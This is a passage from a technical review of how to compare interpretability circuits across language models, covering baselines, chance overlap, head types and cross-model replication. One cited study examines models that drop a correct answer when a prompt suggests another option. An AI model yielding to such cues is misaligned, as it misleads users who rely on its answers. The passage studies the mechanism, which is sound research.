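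Two models' circuits could follow the same steps but have different edges from the input because the models encode position differently. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting representation, so later components can read the token's position from the residual stream. Llama, Qwen and Pythia instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This affects the attention weights but adds no position vector to the stream. In GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. A model with rotary encoding would have to construct such a signal differently.

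Normalisation rescales the input to each component from the residual stream, which affects the size of measured effects. GPT-2 subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while Llama only divides by the root mean square. Gemma 2 also rescales the attention output before adding it to the stream. This second rescaling applies to the sum of the heads' outputs in a layer, so ablating one head in Gemma 2 changes how much the others contribute.

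Finally, tokenisers can split the same name differently. If "Tiffany" is one token in the first model and two in the second, the logit difference in the second model measures only the first piece of the name, and patching has to cover two positions. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used only names that are a single token in every model they tested, a list that each added model can shorten. They could not do the same for arithmetic circuits, and left out Gemma and Qwen because both split numbers into digits.

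### Unequal baselines

Two models can also differ in how well they do the task, which distorts normalised recovery, the share of the clean–corrupted gap that a patch restores. If similar patches raise the logit difference by 0.3 in a strong model and a weak one, normalised recovery will be higher in the weak model whenever its gap is smaller.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit difference | 3.5 | 0.6 |
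| Corrupted logit difference | −3.0 | 0.2 |
| Gap | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Normalised recovery | 4.6% | 75% |
| Range if the gap is uncertain by ±0.2 | 4.5% to 4.8% | 50% to 150% |

A 20% cut-off would include the head in the weak model's circuit but not the strong model's, even though the patch multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by the same factor in both models (e^0.3, or 1.35). The weak model hardly has a behaviour to explain, since it makes the right name only 1.8 times as likely as the wrong one on the clean prompt and 1.2 times as likely on the corrupted prompt. The patch restores 75% of the gap between the two prompts because that gap is so small.

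A small denominator also magnifies noise. The last row of the table shows the effect of an error in the gap alone. An error of 0.1 in the patched logit difference would change recovery by 1.5 percentage points in the strong model and 25 in the weak one. Researchers should therefore report the raw change and the gap alongside the percentage, and set a minimum gap in advance.

Baseline accuracy differs considerably between models, even on IOI. Mueller and colleagues measured 69% for Llama-3.1-8B (the largest of the four), 82% for Gemma-2-2B, 92% for GPT-2 small and 99% for Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They scored the text that each model generated, so a sensible continuation other than the expected name would have counted as an error. Part of the difference may therefore come from models generating other words rather than failing to tell the two people apart.

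Researchers can make the baselines more similar by keeping only the prompts that both models solve, but the finding then applies to those prompts alone. With accuracies of 69% for Llama and 82% for Gemma, this filter would keep between 51% and 69% of the prompts. The remaining prompts are probably easier on average than the full set.

Keeping only the prompts that the weaker model solves can introduce a bias that the researcher had tried to prevent. Suppose the weaker model always answers with the first name in the prompt. If the correct name comes first in half of the dataset, the model solves only that half. Keeping only those prompts removes every prompt with the correct name second, so name order is no longer balanced for either model. Researchers can check for this by comparing the discarded prompts with the ones they kept, and by also reporting each model's results on the full dataset.

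### How much overlap to expect by chance

When head labels do correspond, as they do for two circuits in one model, researchers can compare the overlap with what random selection would produce. Two random sets of k items from N share k²/N items on average. Dividing this by the average size of their union, 2k − k²/N, gives

expected Jaccard overlap ≈ k / (2N − k)

The chance of sharing exactly x items follows the hypergeometric distribution, which Hanna and colleagues use for edges:

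P(x) = C(k, x) × C(N − k, k − x) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of size a. The table applies both formulas to two lists of ten heads.

| Heads in the model | Expected overlap | Chance of sharing at least one | Chance of sharing at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.036 | 52% | 14% |
| 512 | 0.010 | 18% | 1.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.005 | 9% | 0.4% |

One shared head is not unusual in GPT-2 small, and two would occur by chance about one time in seven. In a model with 512 heads, two shared heads are hard to attribute to chance. The same Jaccard value can therefore be much stronger evidence in one model than in another.

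The expected overlap also depends on how finely the circuit divides the model. Two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of 0.01. Hanna and colleagues' circuits of whole heads and MLPs contained about 25% of the components on average, and two random sets of that size have an expected overlap of 0.14.

Uniform random selection is often too easy a baseline, because searches select heads from some parts of a model more often than others. If both lists contain only heads from the last four layers of GPT-2 small, they come from 48 heads rather than 144, and the overlap expected by chance rises from 0.036 to 0.12. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the real ones removes this effect.

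### A controlled test on synthetic proofs

The effect of such choices is clearest when the models and the task are otherwise controlled. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu trained transformers to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Given some assumptions and a goal, the model had to predict the next tactic, a command that advances the proof. Four tasks, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q, needed a single rule. Five, such as proving "(p and q) or r", needed several. The rules stayed fixed while names, distracting assumptions and examples varied at random, so differences between circuits could not come from a change of task.

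The models had eight layers of 128 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Some were dense, which means that all their weights could be nonzero. In others, training forced between 25% and 90% of the weights to zero. Sheng and Fu trained the models on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They extracted three kinds of circuit:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserves the right prediction when everything else is ablated.
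- The extended support graph comes from the same selection method but also includes the parts that read from the stream, route information and write back.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest tested circuit that keeps the model's loss after ablation below a set limit.

Sheng and Fu mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, both after reinforcement learning. They chose these versions because their higher accuracy left more prompts that both models solved. They also examined near misses, failed attempts that came close to the right tactic. They counted how many of a circuit's connections passed through each head and compared the ten heads with the highest counts. They grouped connections by layer, by the type of component at each end, and by whether the components also belonged to circuits for the single-rule tasks.

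| What they compared in the two models | Overlap on solved prompts | Overlap on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties resolved by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Top ten heads, ties resolved at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups, favouring those with high scores | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Random groups, all equally likely | 0.126 | 0.117 |

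In the first row, the two models appear to share most of their important heads, mostly because of how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal counts, and the program took tied heads in the order of its list. If all 1,024 heads were tied in both models, for example, it would pick the first ten heads of the first layer each time and report an overlap of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap almost disappeared.

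A random baseline did not reveal the problem. For solved prompts, Sheng and Fu drew random sets from the 31 heads that appeared in any top ten, which gave an overlap of 0.199, far below 0.666. But the tie rule had already determined which heads were in that pool. The problem was easier to see in comparisons between separate training runs. With ties resolved by list order, models that differed only in their random seed had head overlaps of 0.53 to 0.95, although there is no reason to expect their head numbers to correspond.

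For connections, whether the overlap exceeds chance depends on the baseline. On solved prompts, the overlap of 0.163 is significantly above that of equally likely random groups (p = 0.04), but not above that of random groups weighted by score (p = 0.32). Some low overlaps were still above chance. The models with 25%, 50% and 90% of their weights at zero had overlaps with the dense model of 0.29, 0.33 and 0.17, against weighted baselines of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.11.

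Even a high overlap can be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same sparse model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random groups overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. By the formula above, a baseline that high means each extraction chose ten groups from only about a dozen. The order of the groups agreed much better than random orders did, so the extractions did recover some information about the model.

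Two checks without the tie problem also found almost no shared heads. In the first, Sheng and Fu scored individual weights with a method adapted from EAP-IG and summed the scores for each head. In the second, they ablated or patched every head and ranked the heads by the effect. Both gave a mean overlap of 0.00585 over nine tasks, close to the 0.00534 from random selection. One shared head on one of the nine tasks would produce a mean of 0.00585. The checks used models from a different training run than the main comparison, so they support its result but don't exactly replicate it.

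Some conclusions were more stable than the lists of components. Sheng and Fu started reinforcement learning from models with three kinds of earlier training and ranked these conditions by circuit size. Extracting the core circuit twice gave the same ranking. For the other two kinds of circuit, the ranking was the same whether queries and keys counted as one component or two. However, raising the loss limit from 0.04 to 0.08 changed which condition had the largest pruning graph. Agreement on size does not show that two circuits contain the same components, especially when the circuits are large. Across these conditions, the core circuits contained between 51% and 78% of the available components on average.

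Sheng and Fu also studied "bridge" components, which belong to the circuit for a several-rule task but not to the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy on several-rule proofs rose most in the conditions where bridge components made up the largest share of the core circuit, but that pattern rests on only two conditions. An ablation gives more direct evidence. In one sparse model, removing all the bridge components lowered accuracy on the several-rule tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or more. Results in other models were less consistent, and on some tasks removing the bridge components changed nothing.

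Sheng and Fu recommend that a circuit study report:

- which kind of circuit it extracted
- the extraction rule and the threshold
- how it scored components and resolved ties
- the random baseline
- whether queries and keys count as one component or two
- the level at which it compares circuits, such as heads or connections
- any control tests that limit the interpretation.

The list is useful for any comparison, though the evidence for it comes mainly from one pair of models on a synthetic task. The models were also narrow, with one group solving 96% of problems in the usual format but less than 3% when the problems had more distractors, different labels or a different order. All the models shared an architecture, so Sheng and Fu did not have to deal with the differences in layers, position encoding or tokenisers that complicate most comparisons.

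### Choosing a measure of similarity

Researchers can measure similarity by listing components or by testing what the components do. Only some of these measures are usable between architectures.

| Measure | What it can establish within one model | What it can establish between architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | whether two circuits contain the same components | nothing, because the labels do not correspond |
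| Recall | whether one circuit contains another | nothing, for the same reason |
| Cross-task faithfulness | whether one task's circuit can perform another task | whether the same tasks share circuits in both models |
| Matching by function | whether different heads do the same job | whether both models have heads that pass the same test |

Head numbers are as useless for comparing separate training runs of one architecture as they are for comparing different architectures. Layers and component types still correspond between runs, so Sheng and Fu's groups of connections are meaningful for that comparison.

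Jaccard overlap is reduced by a difference in size, so a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 40-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.25 with it. Recall is the number of shared components divided by the size of the circuit being recovered. The large circuit's recall of the small one is therefore 1, and the small circuit's recall of the large one is 0.25. However, a large circuit also contains much of any other circuit by chance. One that includes 25% of a model's components will recover about 25% of a random circuit.

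Both problems arise in the work of Hanna and colleagues. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they took the smallest circuit for each task that reached 85% faithfulness. The average circuit had 0.71% of the edges for subject-verb agreement and 3.00% for recalling an object's colour. The overlap of two circuits of those sizes cannot exceed 0.24. Recall also mostly reflected size, since the large circuits recovered the smaller ones well but the smaller ones recovered the large ones poorly.

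Components that every task needs can also raise the overlap. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit contained every MLP. Removing everything that all the circuits had in common shrank them by at least half, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Li and Subramani also found that the shared components were mostly MLPs, while attention heads were mainly in the parts specific to one task. Comparing heads and MLPs separately keeps a large set of shared MLPs from hiding differences between the heads.

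Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task works on another, so it doesn't require comparing lists of components. Hanna and colleagues used it to test whether models separate formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuit overlap showed little separation, with a median of 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on the direction of transfer. These faithfulness scores are all low, though a clustering analysis based on them did put the formal tasks in their own group. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole heads and MLPs or of neurons.

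Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness to overlap because faithfulness gives more weight to components that matter more. They also point out that a circuit can score well because it omits components that work against the answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, a circuit could leave out the negative name movers.

Researchers can't run a circuit from Llama in Gemma, because the circuit is a list of Llama's own edges. They can, however, compare two tasks within each model and then compare the resulting scores between models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) does this for verb agreement in several languages, computing the similarity between two languages' patching results separately in each model and never comparing head labels across models. If the two languages' results are similar to each other in both models, the models organise the task in a similar way, though each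 may use a different mechanism.

Another measure of this kind uses circuit size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges, then average the distance from perfect faithfulness. On IOI, the best circuits came within 0.03 of perfect in all four models, while random ones were 0.69 to 0.75 away. This shows that a small part of each model is enough for IOI, but not whether those parts work the same way.

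To compare mechanisms directly, researchers have to match heads by function. They define each function by a test that doesn't depend on head numbers, then apply it to every head in both models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites the example of successor heads, which map an item in an ordered sequence, such as a number or a day of the week, to the next one. For name movers, the test could check whether a head attends to the right name, raises that name's logit directly and copies names in general.

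A test for matching heads between two models has to be strict enough that few heads pass by chance. According to *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), between 43% and 78% of heads in models with about 1 billion parameters mainly attend to the first token. If 60% of the heads in each model fit a description, a random list of ten heads would include at least one that fits 99.99% of the time, so finding one in both circuits would be almost no evidence that the models share a circuit. Researchers should report how many heads pass the test in the whole model as well as in the circuit.

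Heads with the same label can also respond to different signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared the signals that heads in IOI circuits receive. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 kept the same general role but received completely different input signals depending on the order of the names. Two models could likewise each have name movers that respond to different signals from earlier heads. To show that the models share a circuit, and not just a type of head, a researcher would have to patch the connections between the matched heads in each model and find that the heads depend on each other in the same way.

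Wilam's comparison of the two code models shows that a functional measure can reveal similarities without pairing any components. For 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, Wilam identified the neurons in each model that were active in every prompt containing the construct. He then calculated what share of them were not active when the same keyword appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The rank correlation between the two models' shares was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Largely the same constructs therefore had neurons specific to them in both models, even though those neurons stood out at very different depths.

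The difference in depth is less certain than the agreement, because Wilam counted a neuron as active when its activation exceeded the same fixed value in both models. Typical activation sizes can differ between models and between layers, so a single cut-off may count very different shares of neurons as active. With only two models, the study also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data or random initialization.

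## Which findings carry over from one model to others

A good measure of similarity can show that two particular models share a circuit, but not how many other models have it. To estimate that, researchers need to know which population of models their sample comes from.

### What one trained model is a sample of

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that nobody has defined the population of models that a circuit finding should cover. He describes a trained model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Changing any of these gives a different model and can affect the mechanisms that training produces. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small therefore can't easily say whether the finding should apply to other GPT-2 models, all transformers trained on English, or something in between.

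The models available to researchers are not a random sample either, because companies and research groups release them for their own purposes. Few releases vary one property at a time. Statistical limits that assume random sampling are therefore optimistic. If a finding holds in all three model families tested, it could still fail in up to 63% of all families at 95% confidence, even if the three had been drawn at random. Testing more models from one family adds less evidence than their number suggests, as does testing more prompts from one template.

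Whether findings carry over doesn't matter if the aim is only to describe one model. Trott thinks that most researchers want more, because the field has long hoped to find circuits that recur across models. Automated searches might make generalising less urgent by letting researchers analyse each new model directly, but Trott argues that they would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results resemble each other.

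He proposes five "axes of correspondence", modelled on the way neuroscientists compare cells in brains that are never identical:

- Functional: components in both models meet the same functional criteria, wherever they are.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, for example after 2 billion tokens.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
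- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of possible weights.

Claiming that two circuits do the same thing strictly requires agreement only on the functional axis. One functional criterion, given in Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, is that removing each circuit from its model changes the two models' behaviour in similar ways. Agreement on the other axes makes the claim more convincing.

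Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, carry over between models on four of the five axes. They occur in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths, and form at similar points in training. By definition, they also work together with previous-token heads. Trott knows of no study that has tested them on the configurational axis. He suggests that they recur because their function concerns the tokens themselves and directly helps predict the next one. If he is right, a circuit for a task researchers invented, such as IOI, is less likely to recur.

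### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and nine random seeds of each, which makes 36 models, and examined each at 16 points in training. On sentences from ten English stories, he gave every head a score:

score of head h = average of A_h(i, i − 1) over all positions i after the first

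Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, so a head that attends only to the previous token scores 1. He then followed the highest score in each model through training.

The timing agreed closely across models. The highest score began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher level.

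The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14M models, the strongest heads were usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

The correlations probably make the agreement in timing look stronger than it is. Every curve starts low and ends high, so two curves will correlate strongly unless they rise at very different times. The checkpoints just before the rise are also about a factor of two apart, which hides small differences in timing. All 36 models had the same training data and a similar training procedure, either of which could explain the shared timing. Trott measured only attention, so he does not claim that the heads perform the same function.

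Comparing model families is a rougher check on whether findings carry over. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised MLPs. Induction and previous-token heads formed early in all three, within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, though the percentage varied sevenfold. Xu also found that the strongest previous-token head varied in position. It was in layer 6 of a 12-layer model built like GPT-2, layer 3 of Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers, and layer 5 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M.

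### When the other model lacks the behaviour

A circuit cannot carry over to a model that does not perform the task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Smaller models in the same family could not do this reliably, so the researchers could not have saved compute by looking for the circuit in one of them.

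The size at which a behaviour appears is not fixed. By 2026, researchers were tracing multiple-choice answers in Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters. Models of the same size can also behave differently because of their training data. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on only 57% of IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues had measured 99.3% for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which is the same size. The failing model is probably one that someone else had trained on a different collection of web text, and that Xu lists in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. If so, a claim about IOI can't be generalised even to all models with GPT-2 small's architecture.

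### Specific heads

Findings about specific attention heads carry over best between versions of the same model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They collected questions on which the cue made a model switch to the wrong option. They then patched each head at the last token with its value from the prompt without the cue, and ranked the heads by how many correct answers this restored.

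The top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also worked in other models derived from the same base model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned that base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations and patched the same eight heads, which restored 54% to 73% of the lost answers. Patching random heads restored at most 4%.

Further training on similar text can also leave a circuit with the same heads. Xu followed a GPT-2-style model whose training data switched from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads met the threshold for induction heads before and after the switch. However, the second phase was short, and the model was already well trained.

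Longer training can move a function to other heads. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. Some heads stopped performing a function and others took it over, while the algorithm stayed the same. A head's number is therefore a reasonable guide to its function after brief fine-tuning, but researchers should check the function again after much more training.

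Retraining a model from a new random seed usually changes which heads perform a task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories with an inserted memory test. The model had to recall a secret code given earlier in the text. To find candidate heads without using the right answers, he measured how many independent directions each head's output varied in across prompts. This number is higher for heads whose output depends on the code than for heads whose output is the same whatever the code is.

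| Seed | Layers containing the selected heads, counting from 0 | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 4 |
| 271 | 6 and 7 | 4 |
| 149 | 6 and 7 | 5 |
| 256 | 5, 6 and 7 | 5 |
| 123 | 5, 6 and 7 | 6 |
| 314 | 5 and 7 | 5 |

In the fully trained seed-42 model, removing the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Removing the seed-42 heads with the same numbers as those selected in the seed-271 model had almost no effect.

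In the reverse test, the seed-271 model started at 53% accuracy. Removing its own selected heads lowered accuracy to 27%, and removing the four layer-0 heads selected in seed 42 lowered it to 25%. This contradicts one of Xu's figure captions, which describes such cross-seed removals as harmless. Xu concludes that the four layer-0 heads belong to both circuits. That is possible, but Xu reports no test on seed 271 that removes a random set of layer-0 heads. Removing any four heads there might do similar damage, because early heads often support many kinds of processing. The method does select different heads across the six seeds, but the results are weaker evidence that each seed's circuit contains only those heads.

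A match within the Qwen3 family seems to contradict the idea that head numbers are arbitrary. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, removed heads one at a time in four sizes of Qwen3. The 4B and 8B models, which both have 36 layers, shared the five heads that helped the answer most and the five that worked against it most. Even with only 50 plausible candidates, two lists of five heads would match by chance about once in 2.1 million comparisons. The 0.6B and 1.7B models, which both have 28 layers, also shared many positions.

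Gao and Gao cannot tell whether the match in head numbers comes from initialisation, the order of the training data or the task. The task could favour a particular layer, but not a particular head number within it. The models' starting weights were probably related in some way. If so, different sizes from one family are not independent tests of a finding, and the match gives no reason to expect the same head numbers in Llama.

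### Types of head

Findings about types of attention head carry over to other models more widely than findings about specific numbered heads, at least for simple functions. Xu found a small set of induction heads in every model he tested, including models from different training pipelines. Removing these heads made the models worse at continuing repeated sequences.

In the cue-following study, Gupta and colleagues found that the effect was similarly concentrated in a few heads across three model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the top eight heads restored 69% to 92% of the answers lost to four kinds of cue, while patching random sets of eight restored at most 8%. When they selected heads without using one kind of cue, those heads still restored 60% to 98% of the answers lost to that kind in the two models where they ran this test.

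The exception was Qwen-2.5-14B, where the effect was spread over more heads. The effect was concentrated in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a researcher could not have predicted this difference from the model family.

Finding eight important heads in each model does not show that they do the same job. Gupta and colleagues call some heads "readers" because they attend to the letter of the cued option, and others "writers" because patching them restores many answers although they mostly attend elsewhere. In the Gemma and Qwen-7B models, the listed readers had almost no effect when patched alone. The important heads were also found in the middle and late layers partly because the main search covered only a band of about 40% of each model's layers.

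*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* provides the main evidence against shared head types. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on four tasks, using prompts in which every word is one token in all three models. It mean-ablates candidate heads chosen by their attention patterns, and compares most of the task-specific sets with ten random sets from the same layers. The table shows the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points.

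| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different type of attention head. Differences in ability are unlikely to explain this, because all three models prefer the right name on at least 99.6% of prompts. The largest effect, from removing Pythia's previous-token heads, is also unlikely to be the result of general damage to the model, since removing the same heads did not change its accuracy on the Greater-Than task.

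The models may still be more alike than the table suggests. All four types belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and a type with backups can seem unimportant when removed alone, as the name movers did in GPT-2 small. Pythia 1B seems to have similar redundancy. Removing its name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. The type that appears most important in each row of tests may be the one without a backup in that model.

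Accuracy also misses part of what the heads do. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

The study concludes that, across all four tasks, no two of its twelve combinations of task and model share the same main type of head at a comparable effect size. This conclusion depends largely on the effect size requirement, because previous-token heads are the main type in five of the twelve. On a task that asks which city a person lives in, removing these heads lowered accuracy by 32 points in OLMo and 38 points in OLMoE, which most readers would call comparable.

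The study also classifies heads by where they attend, so its "name movers" have not passed the copying test that Wang and colleagues used. It includes only one trained model from each pipeline. Xu's results from six seeds suggest that retraining Pythia 1B could change its circuit too, so the differences in the table may come from architecture, data or chance. The evidence supports expecting induction and previous-token heads in a new model, but not expecting the same type of head to matter most for a composite task such as IOI.

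### The order of steps

To compare the order of steps, researchers have to intervene on the connections between components. Gao and Gao did this in three model families with the same protocol. Their prompts contain short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence.

In this account, heads in the middle layers first store each sentence's class at the label that follows it. "Reader" heads at the end of the prompt then attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them. A gate, a signal that some label has occurred more than once, makes the readers attend to the labels instead of the start of the prompt. Other heads push against the most recent label.

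The table gives results for three connections. For the first two rows, Gao and Gao copied the outputs of 20 readers from a prompt with the classes swapped.

| Measurement | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exchange's effect that the 20 readers carry | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect that passes through the last layers | 64% | 63% | none |
| Share of the gate's effect that passes through the readers' queries | 26–32% | 12–46% | 37–79% |

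The first and third connections exist in every model, and random controls had little effect. The second connection does not exist in every model. In Qwen and SmolLM3, attention heads and MLPs in the last layers process much of what the readers write. In Llama, holding the inputs to those layers fixed did not reduce the readers' effect, so the readers seem to act on the output directly.

An earlier connection in the circuit also varies between models. When Gao and Gao removed the heads that detect repeated labels, the gate signal moved in the expected direction in all three models. In SmolLM3, however, the preference for the right label rose instead of falling, probably because those heads also carry other information. They consider the link from these heads to the model's behaviour established only in Qwen.

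Their standard for replication doesn't require effects of similar size. A connection counts as replicated if the effect has the same sign, its interval excludes zero and the control shows nothing unusual, even if the effect is three times larger in one model than in another. Their summary also lists six of the account's 13 parts as untested in Llama. The shared order is therefore well supported for the central steps, from stored classes to readers, and less so for the steps before and after them.

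The cue-following study adds little evidence about whether findings carry over between models, because Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only one when they held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10 answers, and 3 answers with the writers' outputs fixed. The writers pass on the effects of many heads, so the test does not establish a specific path from readers to writers even in Gemma-2-2b.

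In OLMo-2 models, Gao and Gao saw the copying of repeated labels emerge first during training, then the tendency to copy nothing when no label repeats, and finally the readers' preference for labels of the matching class. The 1B model never reached the last step or learned the task. A study of that model alone would have found the first two steps but missed the one that makes the behaviour possible.

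### The algorithm

The evidence that findings recur across models is strongest for algorithms, meaning what information a model moves and combines, regardless of which attention heads do so. Tigges and colleagues found that algorithms could persist even when the heads implementing them changed, and could recur in Pythia models of different sizes. Gao and Gao extend this to three model families, but only for one narrow task with two classes and at most twelve examples.

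Some of that agreement was bound to occur. Gao and Gao separate the parts of their account that any transformer must have if it does the task from the parts that training could arrange differently. One example is an attention sink for readers that have nothing to copy. Finding this in three models provides little evidence that training leads to the same solution. The parts that were free to vary often did:

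- Two heads in Qwen carry 40% of the information about the new sentence's class, while SmolLM3 and Llama spread this work over more heads.
- When no label repeats, Qwen gives one of the labels on 10% of prompts and Llama on 67%, so Llama's gate is much weaker.
- In Llama, no single head in layers 16 to 27 changes the result by more than 0.12 nats (units of log-probability), but removing 24 brakes together raises the preference for the right label by 1.90.

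Llama's brakes also show that a search for single heads can miss a step the models share. A researcher who tested heads one at a time would probably report that Qwen has brakes and Llama does not. The full circuits contain 189 heads in Qwen, 122 in SmolLM3 and 163 in Llama, or between 16% and 24% of each model's heads. The three models therefore share a division of labour among groups of heads, which would be hard to detect from a list of only the top five or ten.

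This makes the conflict with *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* less direct than it appears. That study removed small groups to test which mattered most, while Gao and Gao moved information between matched prompts to test whether the same kinds of connection carried it. Two models could use the same kinds of connection but differ in which groups matter most. Nobody has yet run both protocols on the same task and models, so it is still unknown whether Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE solve IOI with one algorithm or several.

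Researchers can sometimes find out why a step is present in one model and absent in another. Gao and Gao trained small four-layer transformers on an artificial version of their labelling task. They trained six models on data where following the examples always gave the right answer, even when no label repeated, and none developed a gate. They then trained five new models on data where the examples were informative only when labels repeated. Four learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Both groups had the same architecture and size, so the training data determined whether this step existed. The finding about the gate therefore seems to apply to models whose training data sometimes made copying a label a mistake.

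## A small study redesigned step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how language models identify indirect objects. The study described here and its results are invented. The researcher writes five prompt pairs from one template, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", and changes only the names, place and object. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the researcher averages attention over the twelve heads and compares how much of it goes from the last token to "Mary" on the clean and corrupted prompts. The difference is largest in layer 9 of 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, it is largest in layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through, so the researcher would like to conclude:

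*Language models identify indirect objects with attention heads about three quarters of the way through, and GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B share this circuit.*

The design can't support any part of this sentence:

- "Language models": the study covers two released models, which are not a random sample of any population.
- "identify indirect objects": the right name always comes second, so a head that attends to the second name would give the same result.
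- "with attention heads": the researcher never changed an activation, so the study has no evidence of cause. The layer average also hides which heads attend to the name.
- "about three quarters of the way through": with five pairs, another layer could easily have come first on a different sample.
- "share this circuit": heads that do different things can produce peaks at the same relative depth.

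The evidence supports only a description. On five sentences of one form, mean attention to the right name changed most in these two layers.

### Fixing the claim and the analysis

The redesigned study starts with a claim that the results could contradict. The researcher finds the ten heads in GPT-2 small with the largest patching effects on one set of templates. The claim is that patching these ten together on other templates restores at least half of the logit-difference gap, and more than any of 99 random sets of ten heads from the same layers. The one-half threshold is arbitrary, but the researcher must set it before seeing the result. A separate claim is that Llama-3.2-1B has heads that pass the same functional test as the heads in GPT-2 small.

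The written plan also fixes the metric, the corrupted prompt, the rule for ties and the other items on Sheng and Fu's reporting list. Mahale committed and tagged such a plan before the main run, and drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise. Mahale recorded each deviation in an append-only log, with its date and whether the decision came before or after the affected result. When one of the seven planned search objectives crashed in all 220 of its configurations, Mahale excluded it and reported the failure instead of repairing the software.

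The plan needs a rule for models that do the task badly. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) required a minimum level of competence for its main test. It predicted, before the models were run, that removing one normalisation step would widen the gap between what a probe could read from the activations and what the model answered. Two of the four comparisons met the requirement, and the gap widened in both. The paper reports the other two only as observations.

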